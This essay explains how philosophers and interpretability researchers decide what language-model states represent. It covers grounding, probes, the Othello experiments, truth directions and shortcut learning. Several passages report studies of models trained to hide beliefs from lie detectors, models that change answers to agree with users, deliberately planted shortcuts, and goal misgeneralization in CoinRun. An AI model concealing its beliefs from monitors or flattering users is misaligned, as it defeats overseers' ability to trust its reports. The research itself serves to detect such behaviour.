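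They argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorizes sequences. Their best evidence comes from networks trained on the moves of board games, where strict rules limit what can come next. Ordinary writing is much messier. People joke, lie and make things up, and a model lowers its loss by predicting a popular mistake just as it does by predicting a fact.

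### Cameras, bodies and models trained to act

If this argument works, a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that having one isn't enough. The network CLIP, for instance, learned to match photographs with their captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so a state that responds to pictures of horses may represent only a pattern of pixels that goes with the caption "horse".

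The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far more information about the world than a language model, and would fully satisfy Harnad's demand for sensory connections. But like a language model, it would only be predicting records that people left behind.

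Giving a language model a robot body may not change what its states represent either. In a system called SayCan, a language model divides an instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. If the robot drops a cup, the language model's weights stay the same, so its states represent the same things they did before engineers connected it to the robot.

Other systems do learn from action. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on a combination of images, instructions, and the robot's joint positions and movements. Training can keep a state in such a model because the state helps the robot achieve a certain result, such as an open door. This looks more like a child learning to use a doorknob. The comparison is weaker if the model learns by copying movements that people recorded,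 because its immediate target is then a human record again, and the door matters only because people chose recordings in which it opened.

### Word statistics and human beliefs

Someone can accept premise 1 and still deny that fine-tuning connects a model to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects their states towards the beliefs people express in text and when judging the models' answers.

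This is a serious objection because the loss is calculated from the probabilities of two pieces of text and a judge's preference between them, not from the number of protons in uranium. If every judge had believed that the number was 94, the same procedure would have strengthened the states that produced "94". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes a similar point, that truths about the world reach models only through the people who provide the text and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths.

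However, the same reasoning applies to children. A child learning the concept GIRAFFE from a picture book gets approval when an adult believes the answer is right. If the adult is wrong, the child learns the mistake. But nobody concludes that GIRAFFE represents adults' beliefs about giraffes. It is more natural to say that facts about giraffes affect the child's learning by way of the adult's beliefs.

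This is the distality problem with the judge's belief in place of the image on the retina. The belief is the nearer cause of the reward, and uranium is a more distant one. Neander's solution for the frog was that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the fly. We could say the same here, because the engineers asked the judges to reward true answers and not merely popular ones. But this solution relies on what the engineers and judges had in mind.

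*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) accepts that reliance and builds a theory on it. AI systems are artefacts, so perhaps their parts get their functions from what people design, deploy or use them for, and not from training. The people don't have to know how the parts work. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete serve its purpose. Similarly, if people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, and the uranium state contributes by carrying information about uranium, then carrying that information is its function. If it fails to, it misrepresents uranium.

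This theory avoids questions about which answers the judges compared, and it gives the same content to two models with the same weights and the same use. It also makes content depend on what the user wants. A cartoonist who uses the chatbot to write scenes with glowing green uranium gives it a different function from a chemist who asks about protons, although the activations might be much the same. The theory therefore meets only part of Harnad's requirement that meaning not depend on people outside the system, because people have to want something from the chatbot even though they needn't interpret the uranium state.

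### Borrowed connections

A commenter on the 2026 post thinks that meaning always enters a model from outside, through the people who write the text, choose the targets and interpret the results. On this view, a model works around the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using text that people have already connected to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, including understanding, without states that are directed at the world, which suggests why the workaround might be good enough in practice.

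*The Vector Grounding Problem* answers that a state can get its content from other people without depending on anyone to interpret it. A student's concept of uranium comes nearly entirely from teachers and books, but it would still be about uranium if everyone else disappeared. So the critic has to explain why a connection to the world acquired through other people can give content to the student's concept but not to the model's states.

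Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that before a child learns the word "cat", she has already seen, touched and heard cats, and had feelings about them. The word attaches to a connection she has made for herself. Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects for. In the frog's case, the world selects, the standard of success comes from the frog's own needs, and a useful state is one that keeps the frog alive. A language model learns from text, the judges supply the standard, and a useful state helps produce acceptable language. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the judges.

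Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cell is coupled to the fly, so it stops firing if someone removes the fly. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, because people who had experienced fires wrote about them, but no fire controls the model's states as the fly controls the frog's. In his view, a photograph of a cat doesn't refer to the cat, even though it preserves the cat's appearance and has an excellent causal connection to it. He thinks a language model has even less basis for reference and is more like an AI-generated picture of a cat that never existed.

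In his most vivid example, settlers take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Gravity there is 38% of Earth's, so the settlers begin to use "heavy" and "light" differently. "Outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum. The model may keep recommending that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

These cases are weaker than they look. A model's later layers use its earlier states, but nothing in a photograph uses one part of the picture to guide anything else, so the photograph doesn't meet premise 1. The Mars example shows that a model can be out of date. But advice to step outside is dangerous because of what is outside, and we naturally describe the model as wrong about Mars, which assumes that its outputs are about something. People can also think about Julius Caesar without present contact with him, so thinking about something doesn't require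 present contact with it.

Cojocariu could reply that our thoughts about Caesar or uranium depend on concepts such as MAN and METAL, which we got from direct contact, while a text-trained model has no such concepts. This difference is real, and Harnad uses the example of the striped horse to make the same point. But it supports Cojocariu's conclusion only if every chain of borrowed concepts has to end in the thinker's own experience, not just somebody's. Cojocariu argues for this from the order in which children learn: first experience, then a label for it, then general sentences, then reference. However, an account of how children come to refer to things doesn't show that this is the only way.

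### Matching structures

Perhaps a model's states can represent the world by sharing its structure, as a map does. Williams defines a structural correspondence as a pairing of internal states with things in the world, such that the relations among the states preserve the pattern of relations among the things. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus are each most active in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. On several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest path before the rat sets off.

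Text-trained models contain correspondences too. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard map of how alike colours look to people. Similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few examples that paired colour names with numerical codes for red, green and blue, and it then produced good codes for colours not among the examples. An octopus that had never seen a colour might therefore still learn how colours are related.

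But correspondences are easy to find. Suppose a model's states for thorium, protactinium and uranium lie in that order along a line, matching their atomic numbers, 90, 91 and 92. If we ignore the line's direction, a random order has a one-in-three chance of matching. If all the known elements were in the right order, we could rule out coincidence, but the order would also match textbook lists of the elements and chemists' beliefs about their order. The structure alone gives us no reason to think that the states refer to the elements rather than to the lists or the beliefs.

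Williams therefore requires that the system exploit a correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. A rat reaches the food because the connections among its cells match the layout of the maze. If a model's task is to predict text, the match with the textbook's list may be enough to explain its success. Williams thinks it is still possible that some text-trained models meet his requirement through a correspondence with things in the world. But to show this we would have to say what the model's task is, so appealing to structure doesn't avoid the dispute about word statistics, beliefs and facts. The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* treated structure as a second route to reference, but the 2026 abstract lists only information and selection as conditions.

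### Words that refer through other people

A word can refer to something through other people who can recognize it, as Putnam's "elm" does. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have applied this idea to language models. Each word in a model's training text has a history of use that leads back to people who dealt with the things it names. If a model can join that history, its word "uranium" refers to uranium, even if nothing inside the model could recognize the metal.

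Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that outputs have literal meanings only if the system has certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. They defend this against the appeal to deference. Deferring seems to require an intention too, since Putnam presumably meant to use "elm" as other people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that theories which locate meaning outside the head usually give weight to action, social participation and inquiry that aims at truth, whereas models acquire their representations by predicting text.

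A language model seems to fall between two easier cases. If ants happen to leave a trail in the shape of the word "elm", the trail doesn't refer to elms. If a photocopier copies a page about elms, the word on the copy still refers to them. The model's words come from people's use of them, as the photocopier's do, but the model combines them into sentences that nobody has written before.

Even if a model's outputs refer, that is little evidence that its internal states do. A program with almost no internal states could produce its replies by looking them up in an enormous table. Its word "uranium" would come from the same community and have the same history as the model's. If that history is enough for a word to refer, then the program's word can refer to uranium without anything inside the machine being about uranium.

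In people, deference can also connect a concept such as ELM to its property, as on Margolis's account. Someone who defers to a botanist will change their mind if the botanist corrects them. A language model with a search tool can do something similar when it looks up the density of uranium and revises its answer. If the model's uranium state plays a part in the search and the revision, it is connected to uranium through the word and the experts. This would be a reason to attribute content to the state itself, and that reason depends on both what the model does with the word and where the word came from.

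### Three contents for one state

The candidates for the content of the uranium state can make different statements correct when people say something they don't believe, or believe something false. Cartoons often show uranium glowing green, although it is a silvery metal. Until about 1870, chemists generally gave uranium an atomic weight of about 120. Dmitri Mendeleev doubled the figure to make uranium fit his periodic table, and the modern value is 238. Suppose that engineers trained a language model on the writings of 1860 and asked chemists of that time to judge its answers. The table shows which statements would then be correct on each view of what the state represents.

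| What the model says | The word's distribution | People's beliefs | The element |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modern model says that uranium glows green, as in cartoons | Correct | Error | Error |
| The 1860 model says that the atomic weight is 120 | Correct | Correct | Error |
| The 1860 model says that the atomic weight is 238 | Error | Error | Correct |

After pre-training alone, there is a strong case that a model's state for "uranium" represents the word's distribution. The loss rewards predicting the cartoon sentence wherever cartoons make it likely. A model also develops states for things that don't exist, such as kryptonite, and they help it to predict text in the same way. But people write consistently about kryptonite because they have read the same comics, while they write consistently about uranium largely because the metal exists and chemists have examined it. On a theory like Ryder's,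 where a state represents the common source of the correlations that shaped it, this difference favours the view that the state for "uranium" represents the element.

Fine-tuning for accuracy counts against the view that the uranium state represents the word's distribution, since judges would reject the glowing metal however often it appears in cartoons. It less clearly favours the element over people's beliefs about it, because the chemists of 1860 would have rewarded "120" as the atomic weight. But most of what they believed about uranium was true, such as that it is a dense metal whose compounds colour glass, and they believed these things because of uranium. The state would have been useful to the model because it tied these facts together. The simplest description is that the state refers to the element and the model inherited a false belief about its atomic weight, much as the ancient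 Greeks had false beliefs about the stars. If the state represented people's beliefs, the model's answer of "120" would have been correct, and by the same reasoning so would the answer of any student who learned chemistry from those judges.

This favours the element over people's beliefs only if the state represents something beyond text, and Cojocariu would deny that. The case would be stronger if the 1860 model could choose experiments and its reward depended on whether its predictions matched the measurements. Answering "120" would then have lost it rewards, even though every chemist believed that answer. A critic could still say that the state represents only the instrument readings, because they are nearer causes of the reward than the uranium is. But chemists also depend on readings to find atomic weights, and we don't usually conclude that they are thinking about their instruments.

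## Testing which property a network's internal state represents

In the argument about the uranium state, we assumed that a language model has such a state. A large network produces thousands of unlabelled activations for every token, so researchers have to find a state before anyone can argue about its content. They mostly use probes, which test whether a property can be read from the activations, and interventions, which change the activations to see whether the output changes too.

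### What a probe measures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network trained on photographs has an internal state for doorknobs. She would:

1. collect photographs and label the ones that show a doorknob;
2. run each photograph through the trained network and record the activations of one layer;
3. use most of these records to train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone, without changing the network's own weights;
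4. test the probe on the remaining records.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has its own layer of units, so it can compute more complicated combinations of the activations.

If the probe does much better than chance, the activations carry information about doorknobs. The network computes its activations from the photograph, so they can't carry more information about doorknobs than the photograph does. They can only make that information easier to extract. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye, where the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple weighted sum could identify the object. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the information is easy to extract, but not that the network uses it.

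A probe can also succeed for a dull reason. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input could predict it. The useful figure is

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One well-known study found that probes could predict the coordinates of places from the activations that their names produce in the language model Llama-2. Garg later tried to predict the coordinates from short strings of letters in the names. For places around the world, spelling alone accounted for 61% of the variation. The probes still accounted for well over half of the variation that spelling left unexplained, so the activations carried information beyond spelling. Within New York City, however, spelling accounted for 33% of the variation. The probes accounted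 for 22% in a small version of the model and 36% in a large one, so their scores are not evidence that the model contains a map of the city.

### Changing a state

Interventions test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in it. In a simplified case, the probe relies on a single activation, which is 1 when the image shows a doorknob and 0 otherwise. The researcher shows the network a giraffe, changes that activation to 1, and lets the later layers run. If the network now answers "doorknob", the later layers depend on that activation. If it still answers "giraffe", the probe may have found information that has no effect on the answer.

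In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. Each condition draws on an idea from the theories of content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discuss these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it | Related theory of content |
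|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe | Dretske's and other informational theories |
| Use | The network uses that information to do its task | An intervention | Fodor's requirement that representations have causal powers |
| Misrepresentation | The activations could, in principle, get the property wrong | Producing the state when the property is absent | Function-based theories, especially Shea's |

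Like Shea, Harding includes misrepresentation among the conditions for representation because representing something correctly should help to explain success, and misrepresenting it should help to explain failure. *Representation in large language models* rejects this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. Landau and Keren see the connection with tasks more favourably. They say that if a state's function helps to determine its content, it may not make sense to ask what the state represents apart from any task.

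The conditions exclude many candidates, but they can't be used to distinguish properties that always occur together in the photographs, such as being a doorknob and being round and shiny. Even the misrepresentation condition doesn't help, because we can count the response to a brass ball as an error only if we have already decided that the content is *doorknob*. Researchers need a task where some cases have one candidate property but not the other, and where they know the right answer in every case.

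### The Othello experiments

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small language models on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The networks never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in the tokens indicated that square C4 is next to B4. One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from expert games taken from a collection of about 140,000.

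Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table shows how often each network's top-ranked next move was illegal, and the lowest error the probes reached at any layer.

| | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
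| Errors by linear probes | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Errors by nonlinear probes | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a useful comparison because its activations preserve some information about the moves, which completely determine the board. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from that information. But the same nonlinear probe did far worse on the untrained network than on the trained one, so training must have made the board easier to recover. The trained network also hadn't simply memorized games. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and only 0.02% of the resulting network's moves were illegal.

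To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it in the middle of a game. They used gradient descent to change the activations instead of the weights, with a loss that measured how far the probe's reading was from the board they wanted. For example, they might change one disc from white to black and then let the network predict the next move. They compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Editing cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

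These results meet Harding's conditions of information and use. There is also a good case for misrepresentation, because an edited network predicts moves that are illegal on the real board but would be legal if one disc were a different colour. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probes were nonlinear, so they may have computed part of the board that they seemed to find.

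### Mine or yours

That suspicion was partly right. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the network trained on random games, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, while one for "black", "white" or "empty" never did better than about 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern, and also reports that the new labels worked even for a network with only one layer.

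A toy example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose an activation is +1 when the disc on a square is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc then gives +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, so no single weight can convert the activation into the disc's colour. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by also using whose turn it is.

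Black-or-white and mine-or-yours contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, so an informational theory gives no reason to prefer either. The first interventions don't distinguish them either, because on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. The evidence for mine-or-yours is that one simple code works on every turn. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 and worked about as well as the earlier, more complicated editing. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Some parts of the network also drew information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others only from the opponent's.

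Representing each disc as the current player's or the opponent's suits the later layers, which have to work out the legal moves. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players in these terms, whereas a network that recorded black and white would have to combine the colours with whose turn it is. On Millikan's theory, we would expect the state's content to be what the later layers need, which also seems to be what the state responds to here. A person watching the game would probably think of the discs as black and white, and a researcher who tested only that description would have missed the simpler one.

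### How much of the game the network follows

Garg's comparison strengthens the evidence that the network represents discs as mine or yours and weakens the evidence that it represents them as black or white. His floor for Othello is the accuracy reached by using who placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour. For black, white and empty, the floor is 80% of squares, and the linear probe gets 74%. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 100%, and the probe's share of the headroom between floor and ceiling is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.30. For mine, yours and empty, the floor is 81%, but the linear probe reaches 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom. The network must therefore be tracking the colour changes.

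If a network relied only on the board and whose turn it is, two sequences of moves that led to the same position should produce the same predictions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on championship games would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another, although the board was the same. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The network trained on random games didn't treat the same board differently. The same training task can therefore lead to a fairly general state or a brittle one, depending on the games used.

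Even the network trained on random games doesn't follow the rules perfectly. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. Their linear probes could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and could identify moves that used an occupied square, failed to trap anything, or would have been legal only for the other player. They leave it to later work to test whether any of this affects what the network does.

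There is also evidence that the network doesn't always use the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computes the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can recover every square. Late in the game nearly every empty square may be legal, so a simpler rule could be enough. Yet changing the board state still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network apparently has more than one way to find a legal move.

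A further test separates the board from the moves. In ordinary Othello, a given list of moves always leads to the same board. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules for updating the board, so that the same moves can lead to different boards. When they do, a state that represents the board would have to differ too, while a state that represents only which moves occurred would stay the same.

### An internal marker of truth

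Researchers who study Othello networks can check every square of the board. It is much harder to test whether a language model has a state that represents a sentence as true, because true sentences tend to differ from false ones in ways besides their truth.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could separate true statements from false ones. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that these probes failed on negated versions of the statements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists coherence as one requirement for belief, and a state that marks both a sentence and its negation as true isn't coherent.

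Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. They trained probes on simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences containing "not". They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one. In one model with 32 layers, probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the original sentences and scored about 0 on the negated ones.

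A state that tracks whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result. It would be active for the true sentence "Paris is in France" and also for the false sentence "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, probes trained on the original sentences also worked on the negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's finding therefore doesn't show that language models lack a marker of truth, since a probe can fail because it reads the wrong layer. But the marker Poulis and colleagues found works mainly for recalled facts. Probes trained on simple facts did worse when judging a sentence required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

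Some probes' success is hard to explain by the wording of the statements. Garg tried to predict whether statements were true from strings of letters and words. This worked at least 97% of the time for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe's success when trained and tested on those statements is very weak evidence that it detects truth. But when the same method was trained on the number statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, it did no better than chance, while published probes were right 97% of the time. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction found in one language model also separated true from false statements in 15 models, with scores from 0.94 to 1.00, so further training evidently hadn't destroyed whatever the direction detects.

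In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate truth from what people expect to hear. They used five kinds of truth, including definitions, ethical judgments and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on any one kind generally worked on the others. But it failed almost completely, with a score of about 0.55, when a model had changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the cases together did well on all of them, so some direction carries information about truth in general and meets Harding's information condition. However, pushing the activations along that direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them, so there is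 no good evidence that the general direction meets Harding's use condition.

Probes can also fail when a model plays a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from models playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested didn't reliably flag the falsehoods. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence is. It also compared falsehoods that people in a past era believed with falsehoods nobody believed then. The direction separating the two groups was almost unrelated to the direction for truth. A model may therefore have separate states for what is true and for what a character would accept.

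The table lists properties that could explain a successful truth probe, with cases that separate them from truth.

| Rival property | A case that separates it from truth | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The things named belong together | "Paris is not in France" | Probes from early layers fail, but those from middle layers can succeed |
| Wording common among true sentences in one collection | Statements on another subject | Several probes succeed |
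| What the user expects | True statements from a model told to be dishonest | Probes trained on ordinary statements mostly fail |
| What a character believes | A model playing a conspiracy theorist | Many probes fail |
| How likely the sentence is in text | A popular mistake | Unsettled |

Even a probe that passed all these tests might not reveal what a model "believes". In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hide a belief and used their written reasoning to check that they held it. Methods that read activations worked on models that were told to lie, but did much worse on the 13 trained models. A method that read the written reasoning still worked, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs appeared there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

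### When networks resemble one another

If several networks learn similar states from different data, the similarity may show that they represent the same world. According to Landau and Keren, Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that larger and more capable networks organize their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when some learned from pictures and others from text. In 2024, they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that the networks are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality.

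Their measure compares patterns of similarity, known as kernels. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, such as a doorknob, a lever handle and a giraffe, and calculates how similar each network's activations are for each pair of inputs. If both networks treat the doorknob and the handle as similar and the giraffe as different, their kernels are aligned. Individual activations needn't match, since reversing the sign of every activation in one network would leave the usual measures of similarity between its inputs unchanged.

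However, layers can align by chance, and this is more likely in larger networks because there are more pairs of layers to compare. Suppose that any two layers, one from each network, have a 1% probability of matching well by accident, independently of the other pairs. Two networks with 6 layers each have 36 pairs, so the probability of at least one accidental match is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. With 24 layers each, there are 576 pairs, and the probability is over 99%. If researchers reported only the best match, larger networks would look more alike even if they had learned nothing in common.

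Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that a similar problem affects the evidence for the hypothesis. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger's group proved that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with the size of a network. When the group corrected for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, but some more local similarities remained. The group called this more modest picture Aristotelian.

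Landau and Keren's own objection is that even if every alignment were real, similarity between two networks wouldn't show what either represents. If two networks have learned to respond to round, shiny things and both call them doorknobs, their kernels could match perfectly, but the match wouldn't show whether the shared content is *doorknob* or *round, shiny thing*. If both mistook a brass ball for a doorknob, the shared mistake would make them more similar.

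In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, each made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a way to convert one model's activations into another's, and found that the models had learned very similar features. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probes had provided. The similarity does make it less likely that the board is an accident of one network's design, but it could also arise because all the models picked up the same regularities in the lists of moves they were trained on. To find out whether the shared features represent the board, we still need to compare them with the board and see what happens when we change them.

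### Contents that match no human concept

A probe can detect only properties that the researcher thought to label. The black-or-white labels were a reasonable choice, but researchers using them missed a simpler code for a year. Some states may represent properties that nobody has thought to label or that no human language has a word for.

The Othello network contains some mild examples. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for the discs that the latest move had just turned over, which they hadn't expected because a network of this kind can't update its board one move at a time, as a person would. The network also used this direction. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board where that disc had not been turned over. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), as Cao and colleagues describe its method,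 summarizes each individual unit by a list of alternative disc arrangements, any of which will activate it. A unit might, for example, respond to one line of trapped discs along a row or another along a diagonal, a collection that players have no word for.

A person's concept HORSE doesn't seem to mean "horse or cow", partly because people who mistake a cow for a horse correct themselves when they get a better look. A single unit has no comparable way to correct itself, so there is less reason to reject disjunctions here. If later layers use both arrangements and treat them alike, the unit may represent the disjunction. But a unit might also contribute to several states at once, and then we should interpret a pattern across many units instead.

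Researchers can look for such patterns without choosing labels first. They can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. They then inspect what activates each direction and try to describe it. This avoids bias from the choice of labels but introduces bias from the assumption that a few directions are enough. A 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board in this way, although probes had already shown that the network represented the board.

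So far, people have been able to describe the unfamiliar contents they have found, perhaps partly because researchers notice and publish the states they can describe. For example, no single word means "the discs that just changed colour", but any player understands the phrase. If nobody could put a state's content into words, an intervention could still show that the state affected the output, and researchers could learn to predict when it would occur. But it would be much harder to tell whether the state had ever misrepresented anything, because we need some idea of what would have been correct to recognize a mistake.

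## When training data fit more than one property

A model with only two weights can show what gradient descent does when two properties always occur together. Suppose the model receives two numbers about an object. The door input is 1 if the object opens a door and 0 if it doesn't. The shine input is 3 if the object is round and shiny and 0 if it isn't. In the training data, everything that opens a door is round and shiny, and nothing else is. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and its output should equal the door input. The loss is the squared error:

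loss = (output − target)².

Both weights start at zero, so the output for a doorknob is 0 although the target is 1. The slope of the loss for each weight is twice the error times the input, which gives −2 for the door weight and −6 for the shine weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weights move to 0.02 and 0.06, and the output rises to 0.02 × 1 + 0.06 × 3 = 0.2. At every later step the shine weight again moves three times as far, because its input is three times as large. Training ends when the output for a doorknob reaches 1, which requires

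door weight + 3 × shine weight = 1.

Since the shine weight is always three times the door weight, the model ends up with weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

These weights fit the training data perfectly. But a lever handle, which opens a door without being round and shiny, gets an output of 0.1, while a brass ball gets 0.9. The shine input accounts for 90% of the response to a doorknob. A weight of 1 on the door input and 0 on the shine input would have fitted the data equally well, but training on more doorknobs would not have moved the model towards those weights. The result also depends on the engineer's choice of units. If the shine input is *k* times the door input, its share of the response is *k*²/(1 + *k*²), so recording shine as 1 instead of 3 would have cut its share to half.

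On an evidential account, the data support "opens a door" and "is round and shiny" equally, so only a prior can favour one of them, as with "grue". Starting from zero works like a prior for small weights, because 0.1 and 0.3 have the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit the data. But a Bayesian learner with such a prior would treat these weights as a best guess and remain very unsure about lever handles, whereas gradient descent produces the weights without any estimate of uncertainty.

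Causal theories of content also have trouble with the training data, because every doorknob that raised the output had both properties. If we also consider how the model would respond to new objects, as Dretske does when he separates being a sphere from being plastic, shine is the better candidate. Fodor's asymmetric dependence doesn't favour either property, because neither property's connection to the output depends on the other's. If we set the door weight to zero, shine still raises the output, and if we set the shine weight to zero, opening a door still does.

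A selection theorist can point out that the shine weight produced 90% of the improvement, since for small steps each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss is proportional to its squared slope. On a view like Neander's, this is a reason to say that the output represents shine, whereas on a view like Millikan's, a high output for a brass ball is still an error. Fodor's complaint that selection can't distinguish between properties that always went together applies fully here, although the training history does show which input contributed most to the improvement.

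### Backgrounds, coins and keys

A shortcut is a property that a network learns instead of the intended one because the two occur together in the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks that seem separate are cases of this problem. They add that researchers in comparative psychology, education and linguistics know of related problems, so animals and people may take shortcuts too.

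The older examples come from image classifiers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) mentions networks that relied on watermarks, the background, or text printed on X-ray scans. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how changing only an object's surroundings can change a network's answer about the object. People can also plant a shortcut deliberately by adding specially designed noise to a collection of photographs. A network trained on them learns the noise, which is easier to learn than the objects, and then does very badly on ordinary photographs.

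The best-known example in a system that acts comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end, still playing skilfully. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

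The agent often picked up the moved coin, but this is weak evidence that the coin was its goal, because a coin may lie in its path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

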